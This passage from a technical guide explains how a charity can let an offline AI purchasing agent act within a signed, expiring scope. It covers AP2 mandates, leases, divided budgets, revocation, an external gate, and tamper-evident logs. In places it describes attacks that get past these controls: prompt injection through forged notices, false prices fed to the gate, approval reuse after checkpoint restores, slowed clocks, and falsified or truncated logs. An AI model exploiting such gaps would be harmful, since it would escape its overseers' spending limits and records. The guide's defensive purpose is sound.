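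The charity therefore has to grant the authority beforehand. A person could approve the text of the appeal and instruct the agent to send it four hours before the deadline unless someone has already filed or cancelled it. The agent would then be carrying out a person's decision. Head office may still change its mind during the outage and be unable to tell the agent, so this works best for filings the charity can withdraw.

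Some filings also need a human signature. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, or the party must sign personally if they have no lawyer. The charity should give an outside lawyer the documents and standing instructions, and make sure the lawyer can work without the charity's server. Courts may extend a deadline when their own filing system fails, but many do not excuse a late filing because the filer's internet connection failed.

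If the mast fails instead of the server, clinic A's agent cannot file anything online. Head office still can if it knows the deadline and has the facts, so the agent should send both to a named person as soon as it has them. When a clinic loses contact, that person should check what is due there.

For some deadlines, neither choice is safe. In the earlier example of a supply contract, waiting cost only 50 euros because the contract would simply end. Suppose instead that it renews automatically for a year, at a cost of 20,000 euros, unless the charity gives notice by midnight. If the agent says nothing, the charity owes the money. If it gives notice, the clinic may lose its only reliable supplier. An agent should not make that choice alone, and head office can usually make it well before an outage matters:

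latest time to start the decision = legal deadline − longest expected outage − time a person needs to decide

If the charity plans for outages of up to five days and its manager needs two days to compare suppliers, she should start at least a week before the deadline. If the connection is up then, she can give notice herself or record that the contract should renew. If it is down, an outage of up to five days still leaves her at least two days to decide after the connection returns.

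## Writing the scope the agent carries

Once the charity has decided what its agents may do alone, it has to write those decisions into their scopes in a form that software can check offline.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a published format with a similar purpose. It lets a shopper authorise an AI agent to buy something later, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will develop it further.

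AP2's word for a signed permission is "mandate". Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence goes roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, which contains the agent's public key and constraints such as a budget, permitted payees and dates.
2. A program with no language model shows the draft to the user, who approves it, and the program signs it.
3. The user leaves. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout.
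4. The agent writes a closed mandate for that exact purchase and signs it with its own private key.
5. The user's payment provider and the merchant check the closed mandate against the open one before any money moves.

AP2 calls this mode "Human Not Present". It is meant for when the user is away, and the agent still needs a connection for steps 3 and 5. The permissions can also be short-lived. In a sample from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate allows a payment of up to 200 dollars to one merchant and expires after an hour.

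Clinic A's scope can have similar fields, but during an outage the clinic's own gate has to check them. The gate is software or hardware outside the model that can block a proposed action.

A field in the scope has no effect unless something checks it. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' mandates with what cryptocurrency systems enforce when the agent pays. One common type of approval enforced the total amount but not the payee or the expiry date. In 31,800 trials on local copies of payment code, every result matched what the code's rules predicted, so the gaps came from the design, not from bugs. The charity should be able to name the component that checks each field.

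### The fields in order

Clinic A's invented scope might contain these entries:

| Field | Clinic A's scope | Closest part of AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | Head office's operations manager | Signature of the user or of the agent's provider |
| Device and agent | The key on clinic A's device, and the version of the agent's software | The agent's public key |
| Permitted actions | Buy 40 listed goods from three named suppliers | Permitted merchants, payees and items |
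| Premises | The supplier is on version 31 of the approved list | None of the payment constraints |
| Limits | 250 euros per purchase and 2,000 euros in total | Amount range and budget |
| Expiry | 48 hours after the last contact | Expiry time |
| Playbook triggers | Both refrigerator sensors read above 8 degrees for 20 minutes | None of the payment constraints |
| Anything unlisted | Refuse it and queue it for head office | Unknown constraints count as failed |

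The gate needs a list, prepared in advance, of whose signatures are valid and how much each signer can authorize. A manager who may spend 1,000 euros a month cannot authorize an agent to spend 2,000. She also needs to see exactly what she is signing. An AP2 agent can draft its own mandate, but AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a provider that signs for its users to keep the signing key inaccessible to the agent.

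The private half of the agent's key stays on clinic A's device, so a copy of the scope is useless on another machine. Naming the software version stops an updated agent from using a permission that the charity gave to the version it tested. The key doesn't show that the agent is acting sensibly. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions from an attacker. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the constraints to limit the damage. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes one safeguard, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

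Permitted actions need a range for every value. "Purchasing" is too vague for a gate to check, but "up to 20 boxes of item 4471 from supplier X at no more than 6 euros each" is specific enough.

Each premise needs a value, a source and a maximum age. While offline, Clinic A's agent can check the price on an invoice but cannot ask head office whether supplier X is still approved, so the scope should state how long the agent may rely on its stored list of approved suppliers. If the agent queues an order, someone has to check the order's premises again before it goes out.

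The total limit must cover all suppliers together. Dakota, a payments company, points out in its documentation that without an overall ceiling, each new payee adds another budget. With only a limit of 2,000 euros per supplier, clinic A could spend 6,000 euros with its three suppliers. Orders the agent has placed but not yet paid for should count as spent, as scheduled payments do at Dakota.

A playbook needs a trigger that ordinary code can measure, such as two sensor readings, because a trigger like "in an emergency" leaves the decision to the model. The playbook also needs an end condition and a limit on how often it can run, or a fault could make the agent buy the same spare part every 20 minutes. If two playbooks could start at once, the scope has to set their order.

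The last field sets the rule for anything the other fields don't cover. Under AP2, a checker must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. This stops a device with old software from applying only part of a newer scope. But AP2's constraints are optional, so a mandate with no amount range or budget doesn't limit the amount. Clinic A's gate should therefore reject any scope with a missing limit. The medicines would still stay cold after a rejection, because the refrigerator's thermostat doesn't depend on the scope.

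### Exact rules and plain instructions

Head office could instead write "buy essential supplies from our usual wholesaler at a reasonable price" and let the agent interpret it. This takes a minute to write and covers goods nobody thought to list. But the gate could not check it without a language model of its own, and a forged notice could deceive that model too. The small models that run offline are also more likely than larger ones to misread an instruction.

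AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* argues that trust cannot rest only on interpreting a model's "ambiguous, probabilistic outputs". It calls for proof of the user's intent that software can check the same way every time. This is a good argument for exact spending limits, though it rests on reasoning rather than measured error rates.

Exact rules also block some sensible purchases. If the wholesaler has run out of item 4471 and offers identical gloves under another number, the gate blocks them. Head office can reduce this problem by listing substitutes. AP2's sample order similarly lists acceptable items for each line.

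A precise rule can also contain a mistake. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50 for a range in US dollars. The definition of the budget field doesn't mention cents, and its example is 1000.00. If one program writes 1,000 dollars as 100,000 cents and another reads the number as dollars, the budget becomes 100 times too large. The charity should write the unit beside every number and, before an outage, try a purchase just above each limit to confirm that the gate refuses it.

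The two kinds of instruction work well together. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an online guide that uses the protocol's older terms, describes a mandate with both a natural-language request and exact bounds. Clinic A's scope could include advice to prefer the cheapest supplier and keep two weeks of stock. The agent would use this advice to choose among purchases that the gate allows. If the advice conflicts with a limit, the limit takes precedence.

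Few managers can review a scope written as codes and numbers, so ordinary software should produce a readable version from the exact fields for the manager to approve. If the agent wrote this version, it could describe the scope wrongly.

### How long the scope should last

The scope is a lease, a permission that lapses unless head office renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. A longer lease lets the agent work through a longer outage, but it also lets a revoked permission survive for longer. Let T be the length of the lease, D the length of the outage and r the time of the revocation, all in hours from the last contact:

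hours of the outage in which the agent can act = the smaller of T and D

hours for which a revoked permission still works = the smaller of T and D, minus r

If the second result is negative, the lease ended before the revocation and the answer is zero.

Suppose head office revokes supplier X at hour 10 of clinic A's outage because some of its medicines were counterfeit. The news arrives when the link returns at hour 36. The lease lasts 48 hours, so the agent can go on buying from supplier X for 36 − 10 = 26 hours. Other leases would give these results:

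| Lease | Hours of purchasing in the 36-hour outage | Hours supplier X stays usable after revocation | The same in a five-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 hours | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 48 hours | 36 | 26 | 38 |
| 72 hours | 36 | 26 | 62 |

Under any lease, every extra hour after hour 10 in which the agent can buy is also an hour in which it can buy from supplier X.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. That is hard to apply to an outage of unknown length, but the charity can compare the value of one more hour with its risk. Let q be the chance that head office has revoked the permission by a given hour, b the benefit of an hour's use if the permission is still good, and h the harm if it is not. Extending the lease by another hour is worthwhile if:

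b × (1 − q) > h × q, which is the same as q < b ÷ (b + h)

This rule depends on how quickly the permission goes out of date, not on how long outages usually last. The extra hour matters only if the outage is still going on, so the chance of that affects the benefit and the harm equally.

Suppose that buying from approved suppliers is worth 5 euros an hour to clinic A, and that buying under a revoked permission does 95 euros of harm an hour. The lease should end when q reaches 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5%. If head office makes an important change to the supplier list about once every 40 days, or 960 hours, q reaches 5% after about 48 hours.

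The rule assumes that outages and revocations are unrelated. A storm that cuts the link might also flood supplier X's storeroom, which would raise q and make a shorter lease better. If outages often last longer than the best lease, the charity needs a satellite phone or a staff member who can travel to the clinic, not a longer lease.

Permissions go out of date at different speeds, so they should not all have the same lease. The safe temperature for a vaccine hardly ever changes, while a price may last only a day. Clinic A's scope can keep 48 hours as the maximum and give some permissions shorter leases.

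Spending limits also reduce the harm from a late revocation. If the agent made two 250-euro purchases an hour, it could spend 13,000 euros with supplier X in 26 hours. The total limit reduces this to 2,000 euros, and a per-supplier limit would reduce it to 500 euros.

If the link came back for five seconds at hour 20, a "still connected" message could extend the scope to hour 68 without telling the agent that supplier X had been removed. Every renewal should therefore include all revocations so far, and the gate should reject a renewal that arrives without them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for revoking agents' permissions, suggests estimating how many unauthorised actions are possible from the length of the lease plus the time a revocation takes to arrive. Even at head office, if the finance team removes supplier X but the server that renews scopes updates its list only once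 a day, the server may renew the old permission in the meantime.

### Dividing a shared budget

If all three scopes repeat the charity's emergency budget of 6,000 euros, each gate will approve spending up to that amount. Three offline clinics could then spend 18,000 euros without any of them breaking a rule. If each scope allows 2,000 euros, the total cannot exceed 6,000, and no clinic needs to know what the others have spent.

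This is a form of the escrow method from databases, which the computer scientist Patrick O'Neil described in 1986. It suits totals that many users change at once, such as a bank balance. Each user sets aside the amount they may need, and the others can use the rest without waiting. Later researchers extended the idea by giving each site its own share. This lets the charity avoid choosing between locking a record and letting copies diverge, but only for things it can divide. It can split ten boxes of insulin 4, 3 and 3 between the clinics, but it can't split a single refrigerated van.

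A reserved share can exceed the earlier limit of 200 euros per outage, which was for payments from a shared account.

The drawback is that money may sit in the wrong place. Clinic A could need 2,600 euros while clinics B and C have spent nothing. The charity could give a larger share to the clinic that usually needs more, or allot 1,500 euros to each clinic and keep 1,500 at head office for whichever clinic asks while it has a connection. Before a forecast storm, it could also move money from clinic B to clinic A:

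1. Head office tells clinic B's gate to lower its limit from 2,000 to 1,400 euros.
2. Clinic B's gate confirms the change.
3. Head office raises clinic A's limit to 2,600 euros.

If head office lowers clinic B's limit first and the link fails before it can raise clinic A's, 600 euros may go unused, but the clinics still cannot overspend. If head office raised clinic A's limit first and then lost contact with clinic B, the clinics could spend 6,600 euros between them.

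Head office cannot take back an offline clinic's share. Clinic A's permission to spend expires after 48 hours without contact, but head office still doesn't know how much the agent has spent. It should treat the full 2,000 euros as spent until the clinic reports.

Renewing a scope must not increase the budget. AP2 adds up spending separately for each open mandate, so a replacement mandate starts from zero. If clinic A held both an old scope and a renewed one with separate totals, its agent could spend 2,000 euros under each. The charity can prevent this by giving the budget an identification number that stays the same in every renewal.

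### Passing authority to other agents

Clinic A's agent might try to delegate part of its work, such as booking a courier, to another agent. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover this, so the charity would have to write its own rules, and the safest default is to forbid delegation.

If the charity does allow it, the courier agent's scope must fit inside that of clinic A's agent, with no extra actions and no later expiry. Any money the courier agent receives must come out of clinic A's limit. If the clinic's agent passes on 300 euros, its own limit falls from 2,000 to 1,700. The courier agent's scope should keep the original expiry time, because a fresh 48-hour scope issued at hour 40 would last until hour 88, long after the original expired.

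Revocation is harder when several people have authorised the same agent. Suppose the charity's purchasing manager and medical director have each authorised a shared ordering agent, which has authorised a courier agent. The purchasing manager then withdraws her permission.

Liu and colleagues represent such delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each grantor to each recipient. They assume that an agent keeps its authority as long as one unbroken chain of permissions leads back to a trusted source. The agents that lose authority are then:

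reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here G is the whole graph, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach is the set of agents connected to a trusted source by a chain of delegations. In the example, no agent loses authority, because the medical director's permission still supports both.

Simpler systems can stop too many agents or too few. A system that stops the recipient and every agent below it would stop both agents unnecessarily. If a system looks only at the charity's own records, it could miss a courier agent that belongs to a delivery company and let it keep working after it had lost its only source of authority.

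Withdrawing several permissions at once causes another problem. If the medical director also withdraws her permission, both agents should stop. But a system that processes each withdrawal separately will stop neither, because each time it finds the other permission still in place. It has to remove both delegations from the graph before checking which agents still have permission. In tests on random graphs, processing withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

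Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents, and tested what would happen after 1,960 separate withdrawals. Stopping everything below the recipient gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and looking at only one organisation's records did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, as expected, because its formula also defines the right answer. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how common these errors are in practice. The underlying situation does seem common, since 31 of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted from public applications had at least one part with several parents.

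VERA's main advantage for offline work is that a device can check signed evidence of a revocation without contacting a central service. This took about a quarter of a second with 1,000 agents. But VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so clinic A still depends on its leases and spending limits while offline. When the link returns, 36 hours of revocations may arrive together, and handling them separately is most likely to fail then.

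If an action needs both managers' approval, a withdrawal by either of them should stop it, so VERA's assumption that one surviving permission is enough would be wrong in that case. The scope should therefore record who granted each permission and whether the agent needs permission from one grantor or all of them. A small charity can avoid most of this by having only one grantor for each permission.

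## Enforcing the scope on the device and logging each action

The gate between the model and the tools has to apply the scope while nobody at head office can see what it lets through.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

The simplest arrangement, giving the model a copy of the scope and telling it to stay within the limits, would leave it open to prompt injection, because a model reads its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called language models "inherently confusable". The centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that contain no language model and always give the same answer to the same input.

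*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) gives another reason to enforce limits outside the agent. If an agent enforces its own limits, anyone who manipulates the agent also manipulates the check. The paper proposes putting the check in a centrally controlled network that all of the agent's traffic must cross. During an outage, clinic A needs to keep the check separate from the agent inside its own building.

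*Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) proposes a fixed layer of ordinary code that checks every action, for example to stop an agent from overheating a boiler. The layer works the same way whether the model runs on the device or in the cloud, so an agent that falls back to a smaller, weaker model keeps the same limits. The paper analyses the design but does not test it.

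The separation also has to cover keys and rules. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software that runs the agent holds neither, so a deceived agent can request a purchase but cannot sign its own approval or raise its own limit. Clinic A's gate could run on a small second computer wired between the agent's computer and the card reader. Running it as another program on the agent's computer would be cheaper, but anyone who took over that computer would control both the agent and the gate.

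### One purchase, step by step

Five hours into the hypothetical storm, supplier X's van is at clinic A. The agent proposes to buy 12 boxes of gloves at 5.80 euros each, or 69.60 euros in total. It has already spent 450 euros of its 2,000.

1. **Put the proposal in standard form.** The gate reduces it to fixed fields, such as the item, quantity, price and payee. It discards the model's explanation, so a persuasive argument cannot affect the result.
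2. **Match it to the scope.** Item 4471 is on the list, 12 boxes is below the maximum of 20, and 5.80 euros is below the maximum price of 6. The payee's account matches the one listed for supplier X.
3. **Check premises and counters.** The stored supplier list is recent enough to use, the scope has 43 hours left, and 1,550 euros remain.
4. **Reserve the money.** The gate lowers the remaining budget to 1,480.40 euros and records the reservation.
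5. **Execute.** The gate signs a single-use permit for this payee and amount. The card reader accepts nothing without one.
6. **Store the receipt.** The reader returns signed confirmation of the payment, the nurse scans the boxes, and the gate marks the money as spent.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. If the power fails between them, the clinic has 69.60 euros reserved for a purchase that never happened. If the gate paid first and recorded the payment afterwards, a power cut in between could leave a payment with no record, and the agent could spend the same money again. Reserving first also prevents two simultaneous purchases from both using the last 50 euros.

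*Faramesh* describes the first half of this process in detail. Its gate permits, defers or denies each action. The gate converts commands to a standard form, so in the paper's example, three versions of an email command that differ only in field order and irrelevant additions produce the same form. The gate then computes a hash of that form, a short code that changes if any part of the form changes, and ties the permit to the hash. A permit to buy 12 boxes therefore cannot be used to buy 20.

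On a single desktop-class machine, half of the decisions took less than 2.3 milliseconds and 95% took less than 9.7. The gate denied or deferred all 200 actions for which a check timed out or someone had triggered the kill switch. When 64 programs submitted the same request a million times in total, no action ran twice. All attempts to call tools directly or reuse an old permit failed, but the test tools already rejected anything without a valid permit. Real tools need the same protection. For example, a card reader that also accepts payments typed in by hand would leave a way around the gate. The paper also reports that about 0.07% of executions in normal operation lacked a valid permit. It attributes these to deliberate faults in the test, but they are hard to reconcile with its claim that nothing can bypass the gate.

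### ADF-EA and unresolved outcomes

Faramesh's log records the gate's decision but not whether the action worked. An offline agent often needs both. For example, if it signals a relay to start the backup refrigerator and the relay returns "OK", the compressor may still be broken.

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system that deals with this problem. Each action a device can take has a contract that states when the agent may request it, what effect it should have, what evidence would show that effect, and what may happen if something interrupts it. A device's acknowledgement does not count as evidence of the effect. For the backup refrigerator, the contract might require three readings below 8 degrees from a separate thermometer.

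The system keeps a record of verified effects, unresolved outcomes and remaining budgets. The agent can change its plan, but it can't change this record. When it asks to repeat an action, the answer depends on what the record and the latest readings show:

| What the system knows | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The first attempt failed | Retry, if the contract allows it and retries remain |
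| It worked, but something has since undone it and the next step needs it | Repeat it as a repair |
| Nobody can tell whether it worked | Look for evidence or stop |
| It worked and the effect still holds | Nothing, because a repeat is unnecessary |

A repair counts against the limit on physical actions but not the limit on retries. Renaming the action or switching to another device does not reset either limit.

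The third row is the strictest, and Li and colleagues prove that some such restriction is unavoidable. Suppose clinic A's card reader loses power during a payment and nothing on site shows whether the money moved. Ideally, the agent would never wrongly report the payment as complete, never pay twice and always pay eventually. If the payment failed, the agent must try again to guarantee that it eventually pays. But it sees the same evidence if the payment succeeded, so it would try again in that case too and pay twice. It therefore has to give up one of the three guarantees. For a payment, the charity should give up the guarantee of eventual payment and keep the money reserved.

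The main test compared ADF-EA with direct calls to the devices and with two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls. The test ran each one in 17 simulated situations, including lost evidence, outdated readings and changed plans. In 14 of them the task could be completed within the rules, and in the other three the right response was to stop.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct calls |
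|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with valid evidence, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats among those calls | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Checks of the current state | 199 | 38 | 22 | 22 |

One situation tested whether a budget could be reset. The goal needed three actions, but the budget allowed only two. ADF-EA refused the third action, while all the other methods carried it out. Clinic A's gate also needs to prevent resets, or an agent that abandoned one shopping plan and started another could receive a new 2,000 euro budget.

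In six further trials, a language model controlled a simulated household robot. In three, something closed a container that the robot had opened. The system allowed the robot to reopen it, and all three tasks succeeded. In the other three, the robot put an object in the container, but the evidence that it had done so went missing. The system blocked four attempts to repeat the step, and the agent eventually stopped with the task unfinished, although the object was in the right place. The rule can cause this kind of stoppage, but at clinic A the nurse could often avoid it by looking to see whether the step had been done.

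These results show that the rules work as intended, but they don't measure how often the rules would help in practice. Everything ran in simulation, and the main comparison used scripted requests without an AI model. The researchers chose the situations and wrote their own versions of the competing methods. In a separate test with six new combinations of tasks, ADF-EA failed on one because it required some action to produce a condition that already held. Its guarantees also assume correct contracts and correct sensor readings, and the researchers say that several programs drawing on one budget at the same time would need further safeguards. The 199 state checks use few resources in a simulator, but they could drain a sensor's battery.

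### Clocks that run slow

The gate uses a clock to enforce the 48-hour limit, so an attacker can get around the limit by interfering with the clock. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) examines timekeeping in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Since an enclave such as Intel's SGX gets the time from outside, anyone who controls the operating system can make its clock jump or change speed. If clinic A's clock ran at half speed, its 48-hour scope would last 96 hours.

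A clock that runs slow is harder to notice than one set back a day. *TriHaRd* (2025) notes that an attacker can let a clock run slow, then move it to the correct time when another machine might detect the error. Head office could therefore see the correct time when the link returns and not realize the clock had been slow.

The gate should measure elapsed time on a separate battery-powered clock chip that the agent's computer cannot set. A screen showing the date, time and expiry gives staff a chance to notice an error. A limit on total spending works even if the clock is wrong.

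Many elapsed-time counters reset to zero when a device restarts. If the gate can't determine how long it was switched off, it should treat the purchasing permission as expired. A power cut could then stop even an agent that has followed its rules from buying anything, so staff still need their own way to make urgent purchases.

### Counters restored from a backup

An old backup can restore money that the agent has already spent. Secure hardware alone does not prevent this. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) explain in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that the hardware protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, someone can replace the saved data with an older version without leaving a trace.

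A hardware counter that can only go up solves part of the problem. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes systems that raise such a counter and store its new value with the data as a version number. In the systems that *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) reviews, the device also signs the number together with a hash of the data, so nobody can put a new number on an old copy. Suppose clinic A's counter stands at 7 after seven purchases, and someone restores a backup with the number 4. The gate refuses to use the backup because the numbers don't match.

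The gate can now detect that its data is old, but it has not recovered the missing purchases. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a rollback and resisting one. A system that only detects rollbacks refuses to run on old data, which an attacker can use to shut it down. To resist a rollback, the system must recover enough to continue, which requires a recent copy somewhere else. Clinic A could keep one on a second device in another room. Without that copy, purchasing should stop while the refrigerator keeps running. A power cut between raising the counter and saving the data can also look like an attack, so the gate needs a safe way to finish an interrupted update.

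Agent software can create another version of this problem when it restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent transfer money in a simulated bank, crashed it and restored the checkpoint. The bank would have rejected a second request with the same reference number, but the model generated a new number each time. The payment was duplicated after all ten restorations and in none of ten runs without one. A dishonest payee could cause the crash deliberately, for example by returning a malformed receipt.

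When the receiving service checked only the signature, a restored agent could also reuse a single-use approval on a different target, and did so in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. Clinic A's gate should therefore store its counters and used permits where restoring the agent cannot affect them. It should also assign the reference numbers itself and tie each one to a particular need, such as this week's glove order, because a gate that compared only the standard forms of requests could block a genuine second order for 12 boxes. Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to recognise repeated requests after a restoration, but they have not built this defence, and an attacker might deceive that model as well.

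### Stolen devices and deceptive input

A thief who takes clinic A's device also takes its signing key. A secure chip can stop the thief from copying the key, but not from using it in the device. Requiring a staff PIN before purchases would help, though the agent could then no longer buy anything at night by itself. If the thief alters the gate, the limits inside it become useless, so at least one limit should be outside it, such as the balance on a prepaid card loaded with 200 euros.

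Head office cannot send a revocation to a stolen device that stays offline. It can warn suppliers and block the card if the nurse can report the theft another way. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) lists safely containing compromised devices, especially offline ones, as an open research problem. It warns that revoking or isolating a device can interrupt functions people need for safety. The charity should therefore be able to block clinic A's purchases without switching off its refrigerator.

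An attacker can also deceive the agent without stealing anything. When the agent is online, a provider's filters or head office staff may spot a forged notice, but offline the notice reaches a smaller model with nobody else watching. The NCSC says designers should imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For clinic A, that might be ordering 2,000 euros of unnecessary gloves from approved suppliers, an annoying loss that the clinic could survive.

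The gate keeps the damage within that limit only if the facts it checks are independent of the model. If the gate relies on the agent's report that gloves cost 5.80 euros, a deceived agent can pass the check with a false price. The gate should get the price from the supplier's signed quote, or from the amount that the card reader will actually charge. People can also falsify sensor readings, for example by warming a thermometer with a hairdryer. Requiring two sensors in different places makes this harder.

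### An outage must never widen the scope

Any action the agent may take offline should also be allowed online in the same circumstances, so that nobody can gain a permission by cutting the connection.

A rule such as "ask head office, and go ahead if nobody answers" breaks the principle because it turns a missing answer into permission. The earlier plan for moving vaccines has this flaw if the agent needs approval online but not offline. The charity can fix it by making the permission depend on the temperature instead of the link. Whenever both sensors have read above 8 degrees for 20 minutes, the agent may tell the nurse to move the vaccines. If the link is up, head office can see this and intervene, but the agent need not wait for an answer.

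People can still extend a scope during an outage, though the outage itself gives the agent no extra authority. A manager could send clinic A a larger budget on a memory stick, and the gate would check her signature and the version number. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe similar signed updates for disconnected devices.

Even with this rule, an attacker who cuts the connection benefits because revocations arrive late and nobody supervises the agent, but only within the scope's time and spending limits.

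### What each log entry holds

The gate should log refusals as well as purchases, since a series of refused payments to an unknown account may be the first sign of an attack. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each entry. For the gloves, they might contain:

| Field | Clinic A's entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Buy 12 boxes of item 4471 from supplier X at 5.80 euros each |
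| Rules applied | Current scope; permitted |
| Human approval | None required |
| What ran | Payment of 69.60 euros to supplier X's listed account |
| Effect | Signed receipt from the card reader; 12 boxes scanned |
| Information used | Hash of the quote; version 31 of the supplier list |
| Software | Versions of the agent and the gate |
| Delegation | None |

Each entry also needs a number and a time. The effect isn't known yet when the gate reserves the money, so the gate writes one entry then and another when the receipt arrives. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly because it varies between models and may contain private information.

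In a log entry, precise details matter more than the number of fields. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticise a draft internet standard because its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. An entry that records only "payment made" would not show whether the money went to the right account. They also argue that a logged "yes" in a chat window does not prove authorisation. If the nurse approves a purchase, the approval should name the payee and amount and carry her own signature.

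Storage is rarely a problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system needs 512 bytes per entry, so one entry a minute for 48 hours would take about 1.5 megabytes. Personal data should stay in a separate encrypted file, with only its hash in the log. *aiAuthZ* uses a similar arrangement, which lets an operator erase the data later and still check the log.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. A toy version could start with the code 00, then calculate each new code by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the price in euros and keeping the last two digits.

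| Entry | Purchase | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gloves, 70 euros | 00 | 70 |
| 2 | Refrigerator fan, 90 euros | 70 | 80 |
| 3 | Dressings, 25 euros | 80 | 85 |

Suppose someone changes the price of the fan to 40 euros. Its code should now be 30, because 7 × 70 + 40 is 530, but the table has 80. If they change that code to 30, it no longer matches the "previous code" in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a mismatch, because entry 3 lists 80 as the previous code and the code of entry 1 is 70.

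A forger can also recalculate the code for entry 3, which becomes 35. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final code, 85, can detect the change.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, therefore lets a checker compare its log with a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. Tests of hash chains can miss this weakness. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a chain protected by a secret key exposed all 500 attempts at tampering, but none of the five tampering methods removed the last entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their basic chain detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last entry. Grouping entries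 into sealed batches closed this gap in their tests, although they note that detecting missing final entries after a break-in still requires a copy on another machine.

The end of the log matters most at clinic A. Head office may have the hash from the last contact, which protects the entries made before the storm, but all the entries from the following 36 hours were added after that hash and are not covered by it.

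### Protecting the end of the log

A secret key stops outsiders from recalculating the chain, but a thief who takes the device may take the key too. In 1999, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described how to limit the damage by changing the key after every entry:

next key = hash(current key)

The device then erases the old key. Head office keeps a copy of the starting key and can calculate all the others. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a thief who arrives after entry 30 can forge entry 31 but cannot work out the keys for the first 30. This property, called forward security, protects old entries from alteration, but the thief can still delete the last ten entries and pretend that the device stopped working after entry 20.

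A hardware counter can reveal that log entries were deleted. If the gate adds one to the counter for each entry, a count of 30 with only 20 entries in the log shows that ten are missing, though not what they contained. The count is lost if the thief destroys the chip that holds it.

Keeping copies outside the device helps most. During an outage, the gate could show its latest hash and entry number as a barcode every hour for the nurse to scan with her phone. A thief would then need both devices to hide more than an hour of entries. The phone needs no connection to scan the barcode, and the hash reveals nothing about patients.

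### What a log cannot prove

An intact log may still be false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, modified the program that runs a coding agent so that its log omitted a model's reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed every check because nobody had altered the records after the program wrote them. Similarly, an attacker who controls clinic A's gate can falsify new entries.

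When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, human readers, deciding by majority, noticed only 37% of the alterations. Comparing the program's own record with a second log worked much better. The researchers used this log to record the traffic between the program and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. In one set of tests with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The method assumes that the program cannot tamper with the second log. The coding tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to a 36-hour outage.

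A log also cannot show that it is complete. If the agent finds a way to pay without going through the gate, the gate won't record the payment. The method that Zhao and colleagues propose starts by fixing the exact claim, the period it covers, and the records that would settle it. The charity might claim that every purchase during the outage stayed within the scope. One genuine invoice for a forbidden purchase would contradict that claim. To support it, the charity would need a separate record of every purchase, such as the card issuer's complete list if the agent has no other way to pay. If part of that list is missing, the claim remains undecidable, even if the gate's log looks perfect.

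Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The charity has to work that out before an outage. Card payments leave a record with the card issuer, and a separate thermometer can record the refrigerator's temperature. But if the agent read a patient's name aloud to a delivery driver, there may be no second record. No log can show whether the nurse understood a purchase when she approved it.

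## Releasing queued actions after the link returns

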